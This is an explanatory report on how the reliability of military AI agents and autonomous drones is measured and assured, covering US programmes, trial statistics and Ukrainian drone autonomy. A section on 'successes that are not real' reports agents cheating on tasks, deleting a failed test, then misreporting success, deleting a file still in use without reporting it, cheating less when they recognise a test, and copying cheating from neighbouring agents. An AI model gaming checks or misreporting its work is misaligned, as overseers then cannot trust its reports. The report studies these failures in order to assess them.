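# Reliability, interoperability and trust in military AI agents

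## What military AI agents are, and what is asked of them

A military AI agent is an AI system that pursues an assigned military goal over several steps and chooses its own actions. Some agents are physical machines, such as uncrewed boats, and others are only software on a headquarters network. Armed forces now use both kinds, and commanders need to know how often an agent fails, whether it works with the equipment around it, and how far to rely on it.

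In June 2026 the US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) launched the Agent Network project. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The software company Palantir provides the command-and-control base, and a smaller firm, Lumbra, provides the orchestration software, which coordinates the agents' work. The department wrote that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

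On that description, Agent Network is a decision-support system, because it gives people options and leaves the decision to them. But Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent which picks its own sources also shapes the information from which the commander reasons. Agents also limit the decision when they select the three options from which a commander chooses. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official outside the programme said that many defence offices are starting to deploy agents, and that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

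### Staff software, vehicles and weapons

Agent Network belongs with the software agents that work for staffs and network defenders. Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's operations on computer networks, has made the most extensive publicly known use of them. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build an agent for each job in the command, such as developer, data engineer and host analyst. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported that by August the command had 17 "mission elements" scouring the defence network every day. Other agents draft situation reports or play the attacker in exercises.

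Autonomy software in uncrewed vehicles steers, avoids obstacles and keeps formation. More capable versions also work out how to search an area that an operator has only outlined. Mistakes by this software can cause collisions, which cannot be reversed the way a wrong firewall rule usually can.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). A weapon still counts if its operator can override it. The definition depends only on this ability, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, meets the definition because it can fire on incoming missiles by itself, though it contains no language model. A reconnaissance drone that plans its own search does not meet it unless the drone can also select and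 attack targets.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Cyber weapons show why the definition matters. Before the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the directive neither banned such weapons nor required a human in the loop, and that it exempted cyber weapons from senior review. Army Cyber Command is now planning ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for mainly offensive agents. In documents obtained by Biddle (2026) for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, the command asks contractors for agents that move through an adversary's systems on their own, "identifying and neutralizing" targets. This amounts to selecting and engaging targets,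 and under an exemption like the one CSIS described, these agents would avoid the review that a drone doing the same would face.

### The parts of an agent

Most of the new software agents are built around a language model. Richard and colleagues describe a generic design, and an invented example shows what each part does. Suppose an agent on an army network has the goal to find out why one computer sends data abroad every night, and to stop the transfers if the cause is hostile.

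The goal arrives through the operator interface. An orchestrator, which is a program running a loop, combines the goal, any relevant memory and a list of available tools into a text and passes it to the model. The model returns a next step, which here is to query the firewall log for that computer. The orchestrator runs the query, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The next step may be to retrieve a suspicious file, and the one after that to start a delegated agent, a further instance with the narrower job of working out what the file does. The loop ends when the model returns a conclusion, perhaps a proposal to block an address, or when the orchestrator reaches a limit on time or cost. The whole sequence of steps, tool uses and results is the agent's trajectory.

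An agent's memory consists of working text, which lasts for one session, and notes that persist between sessions. An officer who takes over the watch at midnight therefore receives what the agent learned in the afternoon, including anything it got wrong. The agent's tools determine what it can do. If it can only read logs, the most harm it can do is mislead someone, but permission to change the firewall would let it cut off a supply depot.

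Tools also answer much, but not all, of an objection raised in 2025 by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software firm SAP, and reported by Defense One. Sikka argued that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (the small chunk of text it handles at a time), so it must go wrong on a task that needs more computation than its tokens allow. An agent can hand the heavy calculation to a conventional program, but the model must still pick the right program and read the result correctly.

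A drone that follows waypoints also senses and acts in a loop, but its operator supplies the steps as a list of coordinates. The autopilot compares the drone's position with the next coordinate, steers toward it, and moves down the list once the drone is close enough. Engineers can test the drone with different winds, payloads and sensor errors, and cover the likely range fairly well. The network agent is given only a goal, so nobody can list in advance which logs it will read, in what order, or what it will do with what it finds.

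Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels: the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and loop), and the deployed system, which includes other agents and the human operators. The same model with different tools is a different agent. Assigning the same agent to a watch officer who has forty other alerts to read changes the deployed system, even though the software stays the same. A model's good test score is therefore weak evidence about the agent or the deployed system.

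### Dependability, control and trust

Computer engineers worked out a vocabulary for reliance on machines long before language models existed. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It is an umbrella over five attributes:

- availability, or readiness for correct service;
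- reliability, or continuity of correct service;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, the ability to undergo modification and repair.

They add a second definition that is easier to apply: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable for each use.

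The same paper distinguishes faults, errors and failures. In the example above, an out-of-date inventory that lists the depot's server as retired is a fault. Once the agent reads the inventory and stores "this server should be silent", its state contains an error. If it then blocks the server, the service fails. Many errors never cause a failure, and a good design catches errors before they do. Avižienis and colleagues also note that a system can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification described the job badly. This kind of failure deserves more attention with agents, since a goal given in a sentence or two of English leaves much of the job unspecified.

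US policy now has its own terms, some of which overlap with the older ones. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, requires their systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term in section 6. The examples in the table are invented.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | How a network-defence agent could fall short |
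|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | On ordinary traffic, it blocks a legitimate server one night in twenty |
| Robustness | Maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | It works at headquarters and misreads traffic over a satellite link |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Its instructions put continuity of service first, and it still blocks at the slightest doubt |
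| Controllability | The ability to monitor operation and outcomes and take corrective action | The watch officer sees the wrong block and cannot reverse it |

Steerability concerns what the system tends to do, while controllability concerns what people can do about it from outside. An agent can have either without the other. The Army's Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that defend its networks, has concrete requirements for controllability. They include an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). None of the four definitions contains a number, so the programme that buys the agent has to decide whether "a level of performance" means, for example, 99% or 60%.

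The memorandum also calls for tests of interoperability, which section 6 does not define. Here it means the ability of separately built systems to exchange information and act on it correctly together. Acting on it correctly is the harder part, because two systems can exchange a correctly formatted message while one reads the altitude in feet and the other in metres. In the podcast discussion *Agentic AI and the Pentagon’s Integration Challenge*, Brown, Kandasamy and colleagues (2026) say the main difficulty is getting agents to run on military networks and within working routines, more than building clever models. Brown runs Lumbra and the other guests run similar firms that sell integration, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

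Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", meaning that a person or system relies on another and accepts the consequences. Calibrated trust also requires the operator's reliance to match how well the system performs. Suppose an agent's warnings are right nine times in ten on familiar traffic but only five times in ten on traffic from a newly attached unit. An officer who acts on every warning trusts the agent too much on the new unit's traffic, while one who ignores them all loses useful warnings about familiar traffic.

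These properties can conflict, as they do in Army Cyber Command's practice. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, its head, told the conference that DefenseScoop covered in August that when an agent makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and it retrains. That should make the agent better, but it also means that last month's tests were run on a different version. The new version may handle the corrected case well but have lost some other ability, which only new tests can reveal. Avižienis and colleagues treated maintenance as a form of development, able to introduce faults in all the same ways. Richard and colleagues observe that lasting memory makes the problem worse, because an agent's behaviour can change without an update or any change in its configuration records. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid, but the agent would lose the continuity between watches that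 made it useful.

### The assurance case

Engineers organise such questions in an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument linking the two. Suppose the Army wants to let the network agent block connections without prior approval.

The claim might be that fewer than one in 1,000 of the agent's blocks on the headquarters network will cut off an essential service. The restriction to that network is part of the operating envelope, the declared role, conditions and limits within which an approval holds. To test the claim, testers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the network, and record 3,000 blocks with no essential service lost. If the true failure rate is *p* and the blocks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The testers can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence,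 any rate above one in 1,000.

Applying this result to the real network requires evidence that the sandbox traffic resembles live traffic and that the agent going into service is the one tested, not a retrained version. It also requires evidence that the trials were independent. If the 3,000 blocks came from 30 long sessions, and one early misreading affects every later decision in a session, the testers may have little more than 30 independent trials. Zero failures in 30 trials would rule out only failure rates above about one in ten.

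Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weakest part of assurance for agents. They reviewed 240 published test practices, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and identified eight assumptions in them about the thing being tested. The characteristic properties of agents weaken all eight. They inferred this mostly from documents, since they ran no tests and could not see classified practice. Still, the retraining example shows that at least one assumption, that evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change, already fits badly with how the Army works.

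### In service and on paper at the end of 2026

The most widely used AI tools are the simplest. Nichols (2026) reported in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models, had reached 1.5 million users. At the end of August, Vincent (2026) reported two additions to the portal's models in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Palantir's Maven Smart System already handles much of the US military's targeting analysis.

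Army Cyber Command's agents are also at work, under close supervision. They train in a sandbox, and people check and retrain them before they work inside the Army's network. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, quoted Eubank in October as saying that so far none had strayed and that the command plans to loosen the guardrails in steps. By then the task force had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, but Eubank said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). He also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytic support officer six months. That may well be true of some task, but without the task or an error rate, the comparison measures only speed.

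Agent Network is somewhere between a project and a tool in service. The Department of War "launched" it in June but described much of what it does in the future tense, and promised testing throughout development and fielding, when operational units receive a system. Project Griffin had narrowed more than 100 industry submissions to two by mid-October, with the contract announcements due that week. ECHOTRIBBLE was still at the stage of documents for possible contractors.

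Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It was still taking shape two months later, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the first deadlines for setting it up. The Army has also yet to decide how much freedom its cyber agents should have in a war. After a wargame with executives from 14 technology firms, officials were considering a "risk continuum", a policy under which the degree of human involvement would vary with the situation (Breaking Defense, *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*).

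## How reliability is measured over a long task

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. These results, from 2024, are the most recent made public. Such a percentage is a reasonable start for assessing software that labels one image at a time, but it is not enough to assess an agent that takes a hundred steps to finish a job. A 60% success rate could mean that the agent always completes the same six jobs in ten, or that it completes any given job six times in ten. The rate also counts a badly formatted report and a severed supply link equally as failures.

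### Errors along a chain of steps

Suppose the network agent's investigation of a computer's nightly transfers takes *n* steps, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If each step goes right with probability *p* and steps fail independently, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that every step goes right is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes a ten-step job correctly about 90% of the time and a hundred-step job about 37% of the time.

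The same formula, solved for *p*, gives the step reliability needed for a job. To succeed in 90% of fifty-step jobs, the agent needs *p* = 0.9^(1/50), or about 99.8%, which is roughly one bad step in 475. Small gains per step make a large difference over a long job. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises success over a hundred steps from 37% to 90%. Short tests are poor at detecting such gains, since an agent at 99% will complete a hundred test steps without error more than a third of the time.

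Real agents do not fit the formula well, partly because they can recover from errors. If a firewall query comes back empty because the agent mistyped an address, the agent can notice and query again. Suppose it repairs 80% of its errors. An error rate of 1% then does lasting damage in only 0.2% of steps, and success over a hundred steps rises from 37% to 82%. An agent that corrects most of its errors can therefore outperform one that makes half as many but corrects none. But repair only helps with actions that the agent can undo in time. Repeating a query takes little time, but if the agent cuts off a depot by mistake, the depot has already lost its connection when the agent notices.

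Early errors can also lead to later ones because, as Richard and colleagues note, each output in the chain becomes the next input. If the agent wrongly decides at the second step that the computer belongs to a backup system, it may interpret everything afterwards on that assumption. Suppose such a misreading occurs in one job in five and lowers success on each later step from 99.9% to 97%. Over a hundred steps, nearly all of those jobs fail, and the overall success rate is about 73%. Testers who had checked each step separately, from a clean start, would have measured 99.9% success per step and predicted 90% for the whole job.

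A trial therefore has to be a whole trajectory. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists how fast errors grow along a trajectory among its open research questions. It cites Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers became erratic in long conversations in 2023, until Microsoft limited the conversations' length. The example is suggestive, but nobody measured how fast the errors grew.

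### Success on average and success every time

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of their runs. Agent A always solves the same six tasks in ten and always fails the other four, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each run. If testers run each task five times, A solves 60% of the tasks all five times, while B does so for only about 8% (0.6⁵) on average.

Researchers write success on all *k* runs as pass^k, and success on at least one of them as pass@k. B scores 99% on pass@k, against A's 60%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five versions and keep the one that works. A watch officer usually gets a single run and cannot know whether four more would have given the same result. The officer can also avoid giving A the four kinds of task it fails, but has to check everything B does.

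The same software can give different results on the same input. One reason is that language models are usually designed to pick each word partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues switched this off where the model allowed it, and results still varied. Computers round when they add long lists of numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can depend on how busy the server is. Occasionally the rounding changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks next, and the trajectory differs from that point on.

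They score this variation as outcome consistency. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeeded, double it, subtract one and square the result. They then average the results over all tasks. Agent A scores 1 because each of its tasks always succeeds or always fails. An agent that succeeds on three runs out of five on every task has the same average success rate of 60%, but scores 0.04.

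### Fifteen models, four dimensions

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues drew from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two sets of tasks. GAIA consists of 165 assignments that require web searches, work with files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and pay refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

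Each model did every task five times. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They did not test deliberate attacks.

| Dimension | What the team measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end alike, take similar actions and cost about the same | Outcomes vary in every model; agents repeat the kinds of action but not their order |
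| Robustness | Accuracy after a change, divided by accuracy before it | Most models cope with failing tools and new formats; rewording hurts some much more than others |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results, and whether it separates good runs from bad | The match has improved in recent models; the separation has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common breach |

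Overall reliability, which averages the first three dimensions, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even as accuracy rose. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and does not always use the same one.

The split within predictability matters most to someone supervising an agent. Suppose the network agent reports 70% confidence in every verdict and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't help the watch officer find the three verdicts in ten that are wrong. An agent that consistently overstates its confidence, but reports higher confidence for its good verdicts than for its bad ones, would be more useful because the officer could check the lowest-ranked cases first.

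The safety score multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, and subtracts the product from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits grave violations in 1% of them, though commanders would hardly treat the two as equal. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average for a related reason, which is that rare disasters are hard to see in an average.

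The team argues that measuring consistency separately from accuracy is redundant only for a model that never fails, and that agents remain well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Below that level, two models with equal accuracy can differ in consistency as much as agents A and B.

The results apply less broadly than the framework. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team ran each with only one surrounding program. The team used a language model to judge safety violations. Removing randomness where possible may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since had successors, so the finding of slow progress covers only the period up to mid-2026.

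Rabanser and colleagues also use "reliability" more broadly than engineers do. Their four dimensions cover much of dependability, but not availability or maintainability. The classical definition of reliability is the probability of operating without failure over a stated period. Calculating it requires agreement on what counts as a failure, how often each kind of demand arises and which conditions apply, and they argue that none of these is settled for general-purpose agents. Armed forces may be better placed to settle them than a company with a public chatbot, because an operating envelope that names one network and a list of permitted tasks fixes at least some of these.

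### Successes that are not real

Every measure described so far depends on counting successes correctly, but agents sometimes fake success. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes the check on a task without properly doing the task. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a test that agents can pass through a loophole may not measure what its makers intended, so its results may not carry over to other settings. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that cheating can mislead users when success is hard to verify.

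On 1 December 2026, the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI models cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes results from the same test for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

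| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, the agent had to free space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Differences between adjacent ranks therefore mean little, but chance does not explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

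*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of test runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, but describes the tests as very tentative. In one environment designed to tempt the agent, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after the tester added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If that result holds up, a low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

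*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions of real coding agent use and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

None of these rates transfers directly to a military agent, which has different tools, instructions and ways to cheat. An agent told to reduce the number of open alerts, for instance, could close them unread. The civilian results are still useful for ruling models out. If a model cheats on half of its ordinary office and coding tasks, a programme has good reason to keep it away from unsupervised work until the programme's own tests show otherwise. A rate of 0.8% is much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted to work unsupervised, because military tasks may offer opportunities to cheat that the test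 lacked. The Pentagon faces this choice in practice, since its GenAI.mil portal carries models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose results lie at both ends of the table.

Only trials on military work can measure an actual military failure rate. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has no independent benchmarking infrastructure to test whether Maven has closed its 2024 gap with human analysts.

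### How many clean trials are enough

The reasoning behind the 3,000 clean blocks in the sandbox works for any claim, provided that testers have a realistic task and a sound way to judge success. To support a reliability *R* with confidence *C*, they need enough trials that an agent at or below *R* would produce a clean record with a probability of at most 1 − *C*. Setting *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

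*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

rounded up to a whole trial. For 95% confidence in 99% reliability, that is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so 299 trials.

| Reliability claimed | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times as many trials, while raising the confidence level adds comparatively few. The formula applies only if no trial fails. If one does, the testers need 473 trials in total, with no second failure, to support a claim of 99% reliability at 95% confidence. If engineers repair the agent after the failure, the count starts again.

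AISI recently gave OpenAI's models a very long task, which was to find and carry out an attack on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). That is striking evidence of capability, but with *n* = 12 the formula supports a reliability of only about 78% at 95% confidence. The true figure may be much higher, but 12 runs are too few to show it. The runs also covered only one network, with the model's cyber safeguards disabled, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) specifies. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Testers should decide before they start how to count such a run, or they will be tempted to choose the rule that gives the better result.

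Trials alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest reliability targets. Aviation authorities aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support that figure at 95% confidence, a fleet would have to fly about three billion hours without a catastrophe, which would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight. The evidence for such reliability therefore has to come largely from how engineers designed and checked the system.

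### When trials share their failures

The formula assumes independent trials, but those in the long sandbox sessions described earlier were not independent. Statisticians describe this dependence with the correlation ρ between results in the same batch, which is 0 when the results are independent and 1 when the whole batch succeeds or fails together. With batches of *m* trials, the effective number of trials is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Suppose testers run 300 trials in ten batches of 30, with ρ = 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 44 independent ones. If all 300 succeed, treating them as independent would suggest 99% reliability, but the results support only about 93%.

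Adding cases to each batch hardly helps, because with ten batches and ρ = 0.2 the effective number of trials cannot exceed 50. Splitting the same 300 trials into sixty batches of five would raise the effective number to about 167. With batches of 30, the testers would need about 2,030 trials in 68 batches to reach 299 effective trials.

The divisor comes from the statistics of averages, so applying it to a record of zero failures is an approximation. A bigger problem is that testers cannot estimate ρ from such a record, because every batch looks the same. They have to take it from earlier tests that had failures, or assume a cautious value.

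Agents that can see each other's work may be far from independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in all. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester who counted such a network as 256 independent trials would badly overstate the amount of evidence.

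### Drift from accumulated memory

When an agent has lasting memory, its later work also depends on its earlier work. For example, the network agent might see a nightly transfer from a supply server, decide that it is a routine backup and save a note saying so. A week later, a similar transfer appears on another server. The orchestrator retrieves the note, and the agent reaches the same conclusion more quickly and writes a second note. After a month, it has a dozen notes that seem to confirm one another but all rest on the first guess. As a result, the agent overlooks a kind of theft that it would have investigated on its first day.

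*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most specific figures on such drift. Rath followed 847 workflows, in which groups of agents handled business tasks over as many as 1,847 interactions, and scored their stability on an index of twelve measures. Half of the systems that drifted did so detectably within 73 interactions. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in those that had drifted. Systems with an explicit long-term memory, such as a database or a structured log, retained 21% more of their stability than those that relied on conversation history alone.

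These numbers deserve little weight, because Rath simulated every workflow. The programs imitated the behaviour of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the rate of decline depends on assumptions built into the simulation. Some of the results are also partly circular, because the stability index includes how often people had to intervene and how often agents agreed with one another, and Rath then reports that systems with a low index had more interventions and more conflicts. The work provides a vocabulary and a list of things to monitor, but it can't be used to predict whether, or how soon, an army's own agents will drift.

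Vaid's experiments offer firmer evidence for the narrower claim that what an agent has seen on one task can change how it behaves on the next. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty shared record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. The experiments were controlled and used real models, but they covered one kind of misconduct and did not run for months. Rabanser and colleagues, who note that existing benchmarks evaluate episodes lasting minutes, also leave drift over longer periods as an open question.

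Memory also makes it harder to apply the trial formula. If testers erase the agent's memory before each of 299 trials, the trials stay independent, but they only test the agent as it is on its first day of service. If testers leave the memory in place, each trial can influence the next, and the agent may behave differently by the end of the series. They could instead copy the memory after a week, a month and three months of service, and run a full series from each copy. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability at each age would take 897 trials without a failure, and the agent would still be untested beyond three months.

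## Jamming, deception and unfamiliar conditions

Even 299 trials without a failure are evidence of reliability only in similar conditions. Conditions change in war, partly because the enemy works to change them. The Avengers team, which builds software for Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, met this problem in 2022. It had trained models to spot Russian vehicles in footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, most of that traffic stopped and the models became much less useful, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The team turned to drone footage, in which angle, resolution and object size all varied.

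### Radio links and navigation

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. They depend on a radio link, and many drones also depend on satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out these signals with stronger noise on the same frequencies. Spoofing replaces the satellite signal with a false one, so the drone calculates a wrong position and may give no sign of a fault.

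Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can delay the signal by two or three seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 64 km/h travels about 35 to 55 metres.

With last-mile navigation, a drone no longer needs its link to the pilot at the end of the flight. The pilot finds a target in the video and flips a switch, and software on the drone then tracks the target and steers toward it. This helps only if the software locks on before the drone reaches the jammed area. When recognition worked at 300 metres, the software locked on at the edge of that area. The recognition range in combat now averages about a kilometre, which leaves a margin of roughly 700 metres. Because the pilot still selects the target, such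 a drone does not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

Other methods cover the rest of the flight. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, can hold a drone's altitude, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed zone. Long-range drones must cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide, so they navigate by comparing the view from their sensors with stored satellite and terrain data. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, notes that this comparison works best from high altitude, since a low-flying FPV drone has no equivalent reference images. It also works poorly in low visibility and where the surroundings change quickly.

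Drones can also avoid jamming without autonomy. A growing number of Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands between the drone and its pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam.

### The Ukrainian success rates

CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the "target engagement success rate" from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Steckler repeats the figures as the share of drones that reach their target. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, and CSIS writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. CSIS gives no count of flights and describes no trial in which the same units flew drones with and without autonomous navigation against similar targets. Some of the interviewees' companies make these systems.

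The gain depends heavily on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. For those pilots, a rate of 70–80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times their current rate, a far smaller gain than the headline figures suggest. It is also unclear which flights the rate covers. Last-mile software takes over only after the pilot has found a target, so a rate counted from that moment would leave out drones lost on the way.

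CSIS adds that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, or about eight at 12% and 1.3 at 75%. So the two claims agree, but they may be the same estimate in different forms.

Even a successful strike may do limited damage. Operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily at a weak point. VGI-9 can disable a vehicle without destroying it. One manufacturer, ZIR System, claims a precision of roughly 90 cm.

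The direction of the effect is credible because the software removes a well-known cause of lost drones, but practitioners have only estimated its size. Autonomy had not replaced pilots at the time. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 equaled about 0.5% of the drones it built that year, and it trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

### Weather, decoys and small computers

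A drone that reaches the right area still has to recognise its target. Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary and infrared cameras. Radar and microphones can help, but they also have limits. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week of recordings before its developers can train it to recognise a new type of drone.

Both armies also build decoys, such as inflatable tanks and plywood weapons. CSIS says AI can recognize decoys that deceive people, but also lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic target recognition. Both can be true, because a model trained on last month's decoys may work well until the enemy changes them. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described drones with machine vision as unable to distinguish targets independently.

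An enemy can make target-recognition software's reports less reliable by using more decoys, even if the decoys are no more convincing. Suppose the software identifies 90% of real tanks as tanks, but also 20% of decoys. With one decoy for every tank, about 82% of the tanks it reports are real. With four decoys for every tank, only 53% are. The software's error rates are the same as in the test, but it now sees more decoys for each real tank.

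The drone's onboard computer is another limit. Video at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and a small drone can carry little weight and battery power. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for such computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, so a laboratory score can overstate the drone's performance even without enemy interference. Models that reason about a scene take far longer than combat allows. Larger aircraft have room for better computers, so the limit most affects the cheap drones that armies use in the greatest numbers.

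Ukrainian firms work around it with small models that are trained on small datasets and run on inexpensive chips. They can retrain these models quickly when the enemy adopts a new disguise. But more data does not always help. Steckler describes how developers of self-driving cars trained their software on crash data, which made its evasive manoeuvres so aggressive that they caused more crashes.

### Switchblade and the missing jammers

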